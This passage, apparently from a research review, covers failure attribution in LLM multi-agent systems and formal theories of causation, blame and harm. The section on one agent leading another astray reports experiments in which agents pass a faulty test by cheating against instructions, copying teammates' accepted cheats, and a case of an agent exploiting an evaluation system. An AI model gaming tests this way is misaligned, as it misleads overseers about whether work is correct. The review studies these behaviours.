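The first two rows weight hand-crafted and automatically generated systems equally, while the last two pool all 184 failures, most of them from generated systems. But the two GLM-5.2 rows are directly comparable, and they show that the method matters more than the newer model for finding the step.

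DeFA first identifies which earlier steps each step took information from, then follows suspicious events through these links. In one log, a web agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and the team answered at step 19 with five films instead of six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 included the missing film, so DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the experts had.

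Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace how errors spread. They then ask a model whether the run would have succeeded if each suspected error had been corrected, though these corrections are again imagined rather than carried out. Using GPT-4o, they found the right step in 50% of failures from generated systems and 33% of failures from the hand-crafted system, whose logs are up to 130 steps long.

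### Are the labels right?

Low scores may partly reflect doubtful labels. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined Who&When and found that uncertainty about the correct answer was a major reason why models disagreed with the benchmark's labels. In some logs, a team tries several strategies, and more than one step could reasonably count as the point of failure. For a similar benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that agreement among three experienced annotators, before they discussed their answers, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

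High scores can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that always naming the last step is right 88% of the time on one part of another benchmark and 96% of the time on a second part.

Who&When Pro doesn't rely on people to label the step that went wrong. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so the inserted error is known to have made the difference. On 300 of these cases, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time with DeFA. GLM-5.2 found it 69.7% of the time just by reading the log, almost four times its rate on the original benchmark. The labels are more reliable, but an error inserted into an otherwise good run is probably also easier to spot than the accumulated mistakes of a real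 failure.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns instead of labels. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop's back office and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the original action as a placebo, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

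The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, although choosing the last step works on some labelled benchmarks. Explaining failures also differed from preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs but the worst of five at intervening during a run.

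The score credits any action that makes a failed run succeed, whether or not it corrects the original mistake. For example, if an agent misreads a customer's order and a later check would have caught the error, adding that check counts as a successful repair. This doesn't show that the missing check was to blame instead of the misreading.

When steps interact in this way, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit among them using the Shapley value, a formula based on axioms for fair division. So far the method has been validated only on artificial examples with known answers.

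### When one agent leads another astray

An agent can also make a bad choice because of what another agent did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it was accepted.

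Agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for those that saw only honest work. The behaviour depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

To find out how much acceptance mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejection didn't stop the cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Honest warnings helped more. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated even after a warning.

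Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence, because after the first round nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Import AI (2026) reports a less controlled case from Google DeepMind, in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open maths problems. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful submissions. Other agents later objected to it without human prompting.

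Vaid's experiments also allow an estimate of how often agents cheated only because of the teammate's cheat. With gpt-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. By the same reasoning as for Ann's aspirin, and ignoring sampling error, between 90% and 100% of the agents that cheated after seeing it would otherwise have been honest. With gpt-5.6-luna, the share rose from 44% to 96%, so the corresponding figure is only 54% to 58%.

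When the teammate's cheat did make the difference, several things pass the but-for test. The second agent would not have broken the rule if it had submitted honest code, if its teammate had done so, or if the test had not been faulty. The Who&When rule would select the teammate's cheat because it came first, and would assign no blame to the agent that copied it.

Training can correct both agents without deciding how to divide the blame. Penalising the second agent whenever it cheats teaches it not to copy the first. The first agent learns about its influence only if its reward also reflects what its teammates do afterwards. Replaying the whole team's run from the first agent's submission would then count the copying as an effect of that submission.

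## Formal definitions of responsibility and blame

When one agent copies another's cheat, the but-for test identifies several causes of the broken rule, but in other cases it identifies none. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned it down. Neither passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it, so the fire seems to have had no cause.

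*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses this example to explain a definition of actual cause that Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. They look for dependence under a contingency, which is a supposed change in the other circumstances. The fire does depend on the lightning if the arsonist drops no match.

### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

Let L, M and F be 1 if the lightning strikes, the match drops and the forest burns, and 0 otherwise. The structural causal model needs one equation for the fire, F = max(L, M). In the 2005 version of the definition, the lightning is an actual cause of the fire if it meets four conditions:

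- **Both events happened.** L and F are both 1.
- **The outcome depends on the cause under some contingency.** If M is set to 0, changing L to 0 makes F equal 0.
- **The cause is enough under that contingency.** With M still at 0 and L back at 1, F is 1. This must stay true if only part of the contingency applies, or if other variables keep the values they actually had.
- **The cause contains nothing superfluous.** "The lightning and a sneeze" doesn't qualify, because the lightning meets the other conditions by itself.

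The same reasoning makes the match a cause too.

The third condition matters most when one potential cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. The shattering depends on Suzy's throw if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, as it should, but it also depends on Billy's throw if we suppose that Suzy doesn't. The third condition rules out Billy's throw because his rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, so his throw is not enough to shatter it.

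This works only if the model has variables for which rock hit. If it has variables only for the throws and the shattering, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. A server log has the same problem if it records two errors and a crash but not which error took effect first. Halpern considers it an advantage that what counts as a cause depends on the model, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the situation better.

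A later version allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. The match did drop, so the lightning alone is no longer a cause. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses this version.

### Votes and degrees of responsibility

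If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter is an actual cause of the victory under the 2005 definition, just as in a 6–5 win. Yet a single vote seems to matter less in a landslide. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event in question. Events that are not causes get 0. At 6–5, any of the winner's voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more vote could decide the election, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

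These numbers do not always add up to the same total. The lightning and the match each have a degree of 1/2 when either is enough to start the fire, but each has a degree of 1 when the fire needs both. Engineers can read the measure as a test of redundancy. A component with a degree of 1 for keeping a server running is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means the server would survive the loss of that component and any one other.

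Courts don't always follow this logic. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. The measure would also be awkward as a training penalty, because an agent's penalty for a crash could be halved if a teammate made an equally fatal mistake.

### Blame as expected responsibility

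Responsibility takes the facts as known. To define blame, Chockler and Halpern average it over what the agent considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

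The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. If we use what a doctor believed when prescribing a drug, a doctor who had never heard of its side effects gets no blame for a death they cause. A lawyer might instead use what the doctor should have known, because the side effects are well documented. A third possibility is to use what the doctor believes after the death. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant.

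Degree of blame still depends on counterfactuals after averaging over beliefs. Suppose the server operator knows that a fault is severe and knows both success rates. As before, let x be the number of severe faults, out of 100, that an engineer would fail to clear but a restart would clear. Escalating causes the failure in those x cases, so its degree of blame is x/100. Restarting causes the failure in the 20 + x cases that only an engineer would clear, so its degree of blame is (20 + x)/100. Since x can be anything from 0 to 30, the blame for escalating lies between 0 and 0.3, and for restarting between 0.2 and 0.5. The blame for restarting is always 0.2 higher, but no trial can narrow either range.

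Chockler and Halpern get an exact answer in a similar case by making an extra assumption. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so the expected damage from spraying is $30 before anyone is ill. Once Glenn has a cold, they put Joe's degree of blame at 1/3 and the damage from spraying at $100. Their model assumes that people either always catch the cold, never catch it, or catch it only if Joe sprays, so the spray protects nobody. This is Tian and Pearl's monotonicity assumption, and without it the same percentages would allow any degree of blame from 1/3 to 1.

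### Blameworthiness without the single case

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a different quantity, the degree of blameworthiness, which avoids this problem. It starts from how much more likely a bad outcome is under action a than under an alternative a′:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))).

Take an operator who can't see how severe a fault is. Escalating leaves 27.5% of all faults uncleared, and restarting leaves 40%.

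- For escalating, δ = max(0, 0.275 − 0.40) = 0.
- For restarting, δ = max(0, 0.40 − 0.275) = 0.125.

These are the operator's degrees of blameworthiness for an uncleared fault, before accounting for costs. An operator who does see the severity also has a degree of 0 for escalating.

These figures compare two interventional probabilities, so they don't depend on x. The manager who asks about one failed escalation gets the same answer, that the operator is not blameworthy, whether a restart would never have helped on that server or would have worked 60% of the time. At least one serious definition of blame therefore doesn't require knowing what would have happened in the particular case. If a cleared fault is worth 1 and an uncleared one 0, blameworthiness before costs is the regret of the action, so a reward model fitted to accurate regret labels would already have learned it.

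The complete formula reduces the blame if the alternative would have been costly:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number greater than every cost. The larger N is, the less the costs count. An action's overall blameworthiness is the highest value found by comparing it with each alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the cost term to handle cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on Bob's choice, but few people would blame Bob. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

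Suppose an engineer's time costs 0.3 per alert, restarting costs nothing, and N is 1. The operator's blameworthiness for restarting falls from 0.125 to 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.0875. With N at 10, it falls only to about 0.121.

The cost term discounts the blame instead of weighing costs against benefits. In this example, escalating raises the probability of clearing the fault by 0.125, at a cost equivalent to 0.3 of a cleared fault. Restarting is therefore the better choice, yet only restarting is blameworthy. A policy trained only to minimise this measure of blame would escalate every alert. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such results because they assign blame for one outcome at a time. In the trolley problem, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if diverting it was right. A developer would have to add up the blame for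 every outcome that matters, including the engineer's wasted time, or go back to maximising expected value.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Individual blameworthiness can also nearly disappear when several agents misbehave. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, restraint by one would hardly have changed the probability of a collapse, so each has a very low degree of blameworthiness. The group, treated as a single agent, has a degree close to 1 because together the fishermen could have saved the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this gap "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest that degrees of responsibility might help divide the group's blame among its members, but they do not specify how.

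Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, take up this question for teams that make many decisions over time. They compare the average total reward that the team's policies earn with the most that any policies could earn. The difference is the loss to explain. For any group within the team, they also calculate how much the group could have gained by changing its policies together while everyone else carried on as before. They study five ways of turning these gains into blame:

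- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have gained alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have gained.
- **The Shapley value** imagines the agents changing their policies one after another, and averages the gain from each agent's turn over all possible orders.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages the gain from adding an agent to a group over all groups of the other agents, with equal weight for each group.
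- **Average participation**, their own method, splits each group's possible gain equally among the members who can make a difference to some group, then averages over all groups.

In one of their simulations, four agents each choose between two levels at every step, and the team scores only if enough of them choose the lower level. All four always choose the upper level. The definitions imply the following totals, as shares of the team's loss.

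| Agents needed on the lower level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

Marginal contribution has the same problem as in the fishermen example. When success requires two agents to change, no agent could have improved the outcome alone, so none receives any blame.

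### Four properties that conflict

The Shapley value looks best in this table, but Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the blame adds up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent who contributes nothing to the loss gets none.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if an agent switches to a policy that makes the team do as well or better, while the others' policies stay the same, its blame doesn't rise.

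An invented case shows the conflict. A junior agent repairs servers, and a supervisor can take over its work. The team earns 10 points if the junior is careful and the supervisor lets it work, and 6 points otherwise. The junior is careless, so the team earns 6 points, 4 fewer than it could have.

If the supervisor lets the junior work, the junior's carelessness is the only reason the team earns 6 points instead of 10. The supervisor gets no blame by invariance, and the junior gets 4 by efficiency. If the supervisor takes over instead, the team still earns 6, but now the result would improve only if both agents changed what they did. They get 2 each by symmetry and efficiency. The supervisor's blame has risen from 0 to 2 although the team did no worse, which violates performance monotonicity.

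The conflict matters if training penalizes blame. Suppose the careless junior would earn only 5 if left alone. Taking over then improves the result by a point but raises the supervisor's Shapley value from 0.5 to 2. A supervisor trained to avoid blame would learn not to take over.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where one agent steers and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans with an estimate of how often the first makes good choices. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the second agent could have reduced its blame by acting on a false estimate. Under marginal contribution and average participation, its blame was lowest when the estimate was correct. However, average participation leaves much of the loss unexplained when success requires many agents to change.

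All five methods assume that the investigator knows everyone's policies. When the researchers replaced the true policies with estimates, the Shapley value typically assigned too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. They also tested a cautious version that considers every policy compatible with the data and gives each agent the benefit of the doubt. This version never assigned an agent more blame than the true policies would justify, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to its correct values. Marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

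### One outcome and a determined assassin

Calculating average returns, like calculating blameworthiness, requires only interventional knowledge. In a second paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) instead ask which actions caused one particular outcome. The usual description of a team of agents gives only the probability of each next situation. Those probabilities can't show which actions caused the outcome, just as success rates couldn't show what caused the failed repair, so Triantafyllou and colleagues have to choose a structural causal model.

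They also argue that the Halpern-Pearl definition works poorly when agents react to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the version of the definition that holds other events at their actual values, the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death, because moving the antidote to the wine would save the victim if the poison stayed there. But in a replay that let the assassin respond, the assassin would poison the water instead, and the victim would still die.

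Their own definition begins with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome. An action in this set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered run as in the real one. Otherwise the action belongs to the contingency. Under this definition, the assassin's poisoning of the wine is a cause of the death, but the bodyguard's choice is not.

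Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility has a related flaw, in that it can assign less responsibility to a more determined killer. An assassin who poisons the water once, and would have given up if prevented, has a degree of 1. An assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because saving the victim requires two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own contingent actions in its favour.

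To see how often such cases arise, they simulated a card game between two teams of two and, for each of five deck sizes, analysed 50 games that one team failed to win. In half of the six-card games, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted at least 2 of the team's 12 actions as parts of causes rather than contingencies, and the but-for test misplaced at least 3. Correcting these errors and the bodyguard type changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Even a simple five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. The researchers knew every player's policy and every random number, and found the causes by exhaustive search.

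### What a reward model would need

The definitions differ in how much a system would have to know to calculate them.

| Quantity | What it requires | Depends on counterfactuals in single cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cause and degree of responsibility | A structural causal model and the background facts of the case | Yes |
| Degree of blame | The agent's probabilities for such models and facts | Yes |
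| Degree of blameworthiness | The agent's probability of the outcome under each available action, the costs, and N | No |
| Blame for a team's average loss | Every agent's policy, and the best that each group could have achieved | No |

A reward model that receives only a prompt and a response has none of these as separate inputs. It may learn to imitate people's verdicts, but calculating blameworthiness would require information about which actions the policy could have taken and what information it had. Without this, the model might assign an assistant that couldn't see how severe a fault was the same blame as one that could.

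Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, try to learn the components of blameworthiness from records of decisions. To get from P(outcome | a) to P(outcome | do(a)), they adjust for the recorded context, which they assume includes every direct cause of the decision. The same adjustment works for the server log only if the log records severity. If nobody supplies the values of the outcomes, their system infers them by assuming that people choose each option with probability proportional to its expected value.

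The evidence for this second assumption was mixed. In a management game with over 1,000 players, strategies that people used more often did not clearly make them happier. In a survey about trolley problems, the values the system inferred for different people's lives closely matched how often respondents chose to save them, but the system had learned those values from the same choices. The resulting blame scores looked sensible. For example, diverting the trolley got a score of 0 for the deaths of five people on the main track when compared with doing nothing, and 0.307 when compared with all the alternatives, including sacrificing oneself. Hammond and Belle checked such scores only for plausibility, not against people's own judgements of blame.

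These definitions can also be hard to compute. To decide whether an event is an actual cause, a program has to search for a contingency and then check conditions over many combinations of other variables. In general this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. Blameworthiness is easier to compute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time required grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible, but that number can double with every yes-or-no variable. Hammond and Belle kept the number manageable by ruling out impossible combinations, which left 180 of about 8.4 million in the trolley survey.

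### Norms and intentions

One objection to all these measures is that people who blame someone also care about what the person intended and which rules applied. Chockler and Halpern concede that they deliberately left out intentions, but their measure of blame does take beliefs into account. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills someone has a degree of responsibility of 1, but a degree of blame of 0 if the child had no idea that this could happen.

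Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have chosen the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Someone who diverts the trolley to save five people would do so even if the person on the other track were sure to survive, so they don't intend that person's death. By the same test, an assistant flatters its reviewers in order to raise its rating if it would stop when flattery could not change the rating.

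The test needs the agent's utility function, which developers don't have for a trained policy and would have to infer from its behaviour. The result also depends on how the causal model divides events into variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. The agent counts as intending the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for being hit and dying, but as intending the death too if one variable covers both.

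Norms enter the formal accounts through the modeller's choices. One is which beliefs to judge a person by. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver by the accident risk the driver should have recognised. Another is the default action, which is what people would ordinarily expect someone to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare actions with this default when assigning praise. Without it, Bob would deserve credit for Tom's survival whenever he refrained from shooting him. A third is which events can be causes. A forest fire needs oxygen, but lawyers usually treat oxygen as a background condition, and Halpern can do the same by leaving it out of the variables that the model explains.

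Researchers have also extended the Halpern-Pearl definition with a ranking of how normal different situations are. This corrects many odd verdicts, but not the one about the bodyguard. The victim survives only in the situation where the assassin poisons the drink knowing that it contains the antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that if this situation counts as too abnormal to consider, the death has no cause under the extended definition.

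The formal accounts can therefore include norms, but someone has to supply them. Two developers who agree on every success rate may still blame an assistant differently because they disagree about what it should have checked or what it would normally have done. Human approval is one source of norms, since reviewers apply their own when they judge a ticket. Definitions of harm based on actual causation need norms too, because they also compare an action with a default.

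## Whether avoiding harm requires counterfactuals

On the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not taken it. Richens and colleagues turned this account into a formula and used it to argue that the usual training objectives can't reliably avoid harm. Because their argument covers rewards learned from human feedback, it is the most direct argument that learning from approval needs counterfactuals.

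### The harm formula

In their main example, 80% of patients survive under either of two treatments, but only the second kills some patients who would have lived without it. To calculate how many, Richens and colleagues specify a structural causal model in which three hidden traits determine what happens to each patient:

- **Robustness:** half of patients would recover untreated.
- **Resistance:** treatment 1 has no effect on 40% of patients and cures the rest.
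- **Allergy:** treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and cures the rest.

They assume the traits are independent. Treatment 1 doesn't change what happens to resistant patients, so it never kills anyone. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy. Half of these people are robust, so 10% of all patients would have recovered untreated but die from treatment 2.

The formula for harm is

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

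U(actual) is the patient's utility, or how well off they are, after the treatment they received. U(default) is what their utility would have been under a default action, here no treatment. The average covers every outcome that might have occurred under the default, given what the doctor knows about the case, including how it actually turned out. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient who dies after treatment 2 suffers a harm of 0.5, because there was a 50% chance that they would have recovered without it, while a patient who dies after treatment 1 suffers none. Patients who would have been worse off under the default count towards a treatment's benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

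Before treating anyone, a doctor can average over the possible results as well. By Theorem 1 in the paper, a treatment's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage in expected utility over the default. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both come to 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no preference between them. Richens and colleagues propose maximising a harm-penalised utility instead:

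V = U − λ × harm.

The number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the investment returns, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty, because it treats losses from the market like losses it has caused itself. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels. It makes the trade if λ, the weight on harm, is at least about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

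### A lower dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a model that other researchers had fitted to several clinical trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, and the default is a dose of zero. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. By giving up 2% of the drug's effect, a doctor could reduce the expected harm by 90%.

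However, the harm was tiny to begin with. Under the paper's formula and parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at the most effective dose, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Removing 90% of it reduces the improvement by about 0.2 points and prevents less than 0.005 points of harm. This is worthwhile only to someone who cares far more about harm than about benefit, which is why λ has to be so large.

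The estimate also depends on the assumption that a patient's random variation would have been the same at any dose, and so cancels out of the comparison. No trial can test this. If the variation changed with the dose, the expected harm would be larger.

### Theorem 4

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of a score J that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that occurred. A reward model provides such a score. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if a policy that maximises it may take such an action.

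Theorem 2 states that the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment, as long as λ is above 0. By Theorem 3, maximising a person's own expected utility becomes strictly harmful after some change in the environment. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective:

- **Condition:** the person's utility depends on outcomes for the default action and two others. This means that, for any two of the three actions, the best possible result of either is better than the worst possible result of the other.
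- **Conclusion:** for any factual objective J, there is a shift in outcomes after which J is strictly harmful. A shift in outcomes is a change in how the action, the context and chance produce the result.

Retraining after the shift doesn't help if J stays the same. Suppose the raters at one hospital know about the allergy, so they score deaths under treatment 2 lower than deaths under treatment 1. A policy trained on these scores prescribes treatment 1, as doctors would. At a second hospital, treatment 1 instead causes the fatal allergic reaction, while treatment 2 merely fails to help some patients. Survival is still 80% under both. If developers retrain the policy there with the same J, the scores are the same and the policy again prescribes treatment 1. A J that favoured treatment 2 would be right at the second hospital but wrong at the first. The proof constructs pairs of environments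 like these two hospitals, in which the harm differs but the observable statistics are identical.

The theorem has an unstated exception. A score that rewards only the default action is never strictly harmful, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by comparing only the other two actions. The exception is of little use, since an agent trained on such a score would never treat anyone. A more important limitation is that the theorem shows only that a harmful shift exists, not how often one would occur in practice.

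### New feedback and causes of death

Developers can change J by collecting new feedback after a shift and training a new reward model. Raters at the second hospital who knew that treatment 1 was causing the allergy would mark down deaths under treatment 1, and the new reward model would favour treatment 2. This is consistent with Theorem 4, which implies only that the new reward model would fail after some further shift.

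But the raters have to know what has changed. If they saw only which treatment each patient received and whether the patient survived, they would have no reason to score the second hospital differently from the first. They would also need autopsies or an understanding of how the drugs work. The theorem therefore still applies to new feedback unless that feedback draws on causal knowledge from outside the recorded outcomes.

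Recording why each patient died adds some of this knowledge to the data. Suppose the record shows whether each death was caused by the disease or by an allergic reaction. A fixed J can then penalise allergic deaths under any treatment, and it will favour the right treatment at both hospitals.

This solves only part of the problem. Half of the patients who die of the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, and J penalises their deaths as heavily as the others. That share can also change without affecting the record. Suppose two drugs each cause a fatal allergic reaction in 20% of patients and cure the rest. The first kills only patients whom the disease would have killed, so it does no harm by the formula. The second kills only patients who would have recovered, so it harms 20% of patients. Both drugs produce the same records, so no score based on those records would change if the drugs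 swapped roles at another hospital. Theorem 4 therefore still applies when the outcome includes the cause of death.

A test that identified robust patients before treatment would close this gap for as long as it remained accurate, because J could then penalise deaths among those patients.

### What survival rates leave open

The harm-penalised utility depends on outside knowledge too. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent has the correct causal model of each environment, including the one after the shift. An agent that had to learn its model from survival rates alone could not tell the two hospitals apart, whatever objective it maximised.

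The same is true of the original example. Let x be the number of patients, out of 100, who die under a treatment but would have recovered without it.

| | Would recover untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers with treatment | 50 − x | 30 + x | 80 |
| Dies with treatment | x | 20 − x | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The table is the same for both treatments, and x can be anything from 0 to 20, so survival rates allow either treatment to harm from 0 to 20% of patients. The difference in harm comes entirely from two assumptions in the causal model. Richens and colleagues stipulate that when Treatment 1 fails, the disease takes its usual course, which makes x 0. For Treatment 2, they assume that the allergy is equally common among robust patients and others, which makes x 10.

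When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. This guarantees enough caution, but here it gives both treatments a penalty of 0.2 × λ, so the agent is again indifferent between them. With λ above 1.5, the agent would prefer to leave patients untreated even if the only available drug never harmed anyone.

Observing an agent's decisions doesn't reveal how much harm it expects to cause, for much the same reason. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that acts on an internal causal model. They assume that this model correctly predicts the average effects of the system's decisions in familiar circumstances. Even so, an observer can only narrow down the system's beliefs about harm. If it prescribes treatment 2, it may believe that it is harming none of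 its patients or as many as 20% of them. (The bounds printed in the paper would give 30% to 50%, but that is the range for patients who recover with or without treatment.)

The observer may not even be able to predict what the system will do with new patients. In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The system then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One internal model that fits all the earlier results predicts success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, which would lead the system to choose A. Another fits them equally well but predicts 40% for A and 80% for B, which would lead it to choose B.

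### A rival definition

Recording causes of death raises another problem. Suppose an allergic reaction kills a patient a moment before the disease would have. If only survival matters, the reaction does not count as harm under the formula, because the patient would have died anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider such results wrong in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. The allergic reaction caused the death, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

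Their definition therefore uses actual causation instead of the but-for test. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets a third:

- **Low utility:** the person ends up below a default level of utility.
- **Causation:** the action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.
- **Nothing worse avoided:** the alternative would not in fact have led to an even worse outcome.

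The third condition matters when an action prevents something worse. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver, less severely than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob argues that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that the parties disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

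The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Richens and colleagues have a second version of their formula, which counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. It gives the intuitive verdict that a thief harms Bob by robbing him, even if another thief would have robbed him just afterward. Both groups also need someone to supply a norm. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he had thought of giving to Robin, he has failed to benefit Robin but has not harmed him. If Robin is his caddy and gets new clubs every season, however, keeping the clubs does harm him. One group expresses this expectation as a default action and the other as a default utility, but they reach the same answer.

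Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm under the formula. For example, a doctor who follows clinical guidelines might prescribe a drug that triggers a rare allergic reaction worse than the illness. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be what the doctor ought to do. If the baseline is no treatment, the reaction counts as harm under the formula. The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that without a rule for choosing causal paths, an investigator can choose whichever paths give the desired verdict. Richens and colleagues regard the choice of paths as part of the question, as it is in studies of direct and indirect effects.

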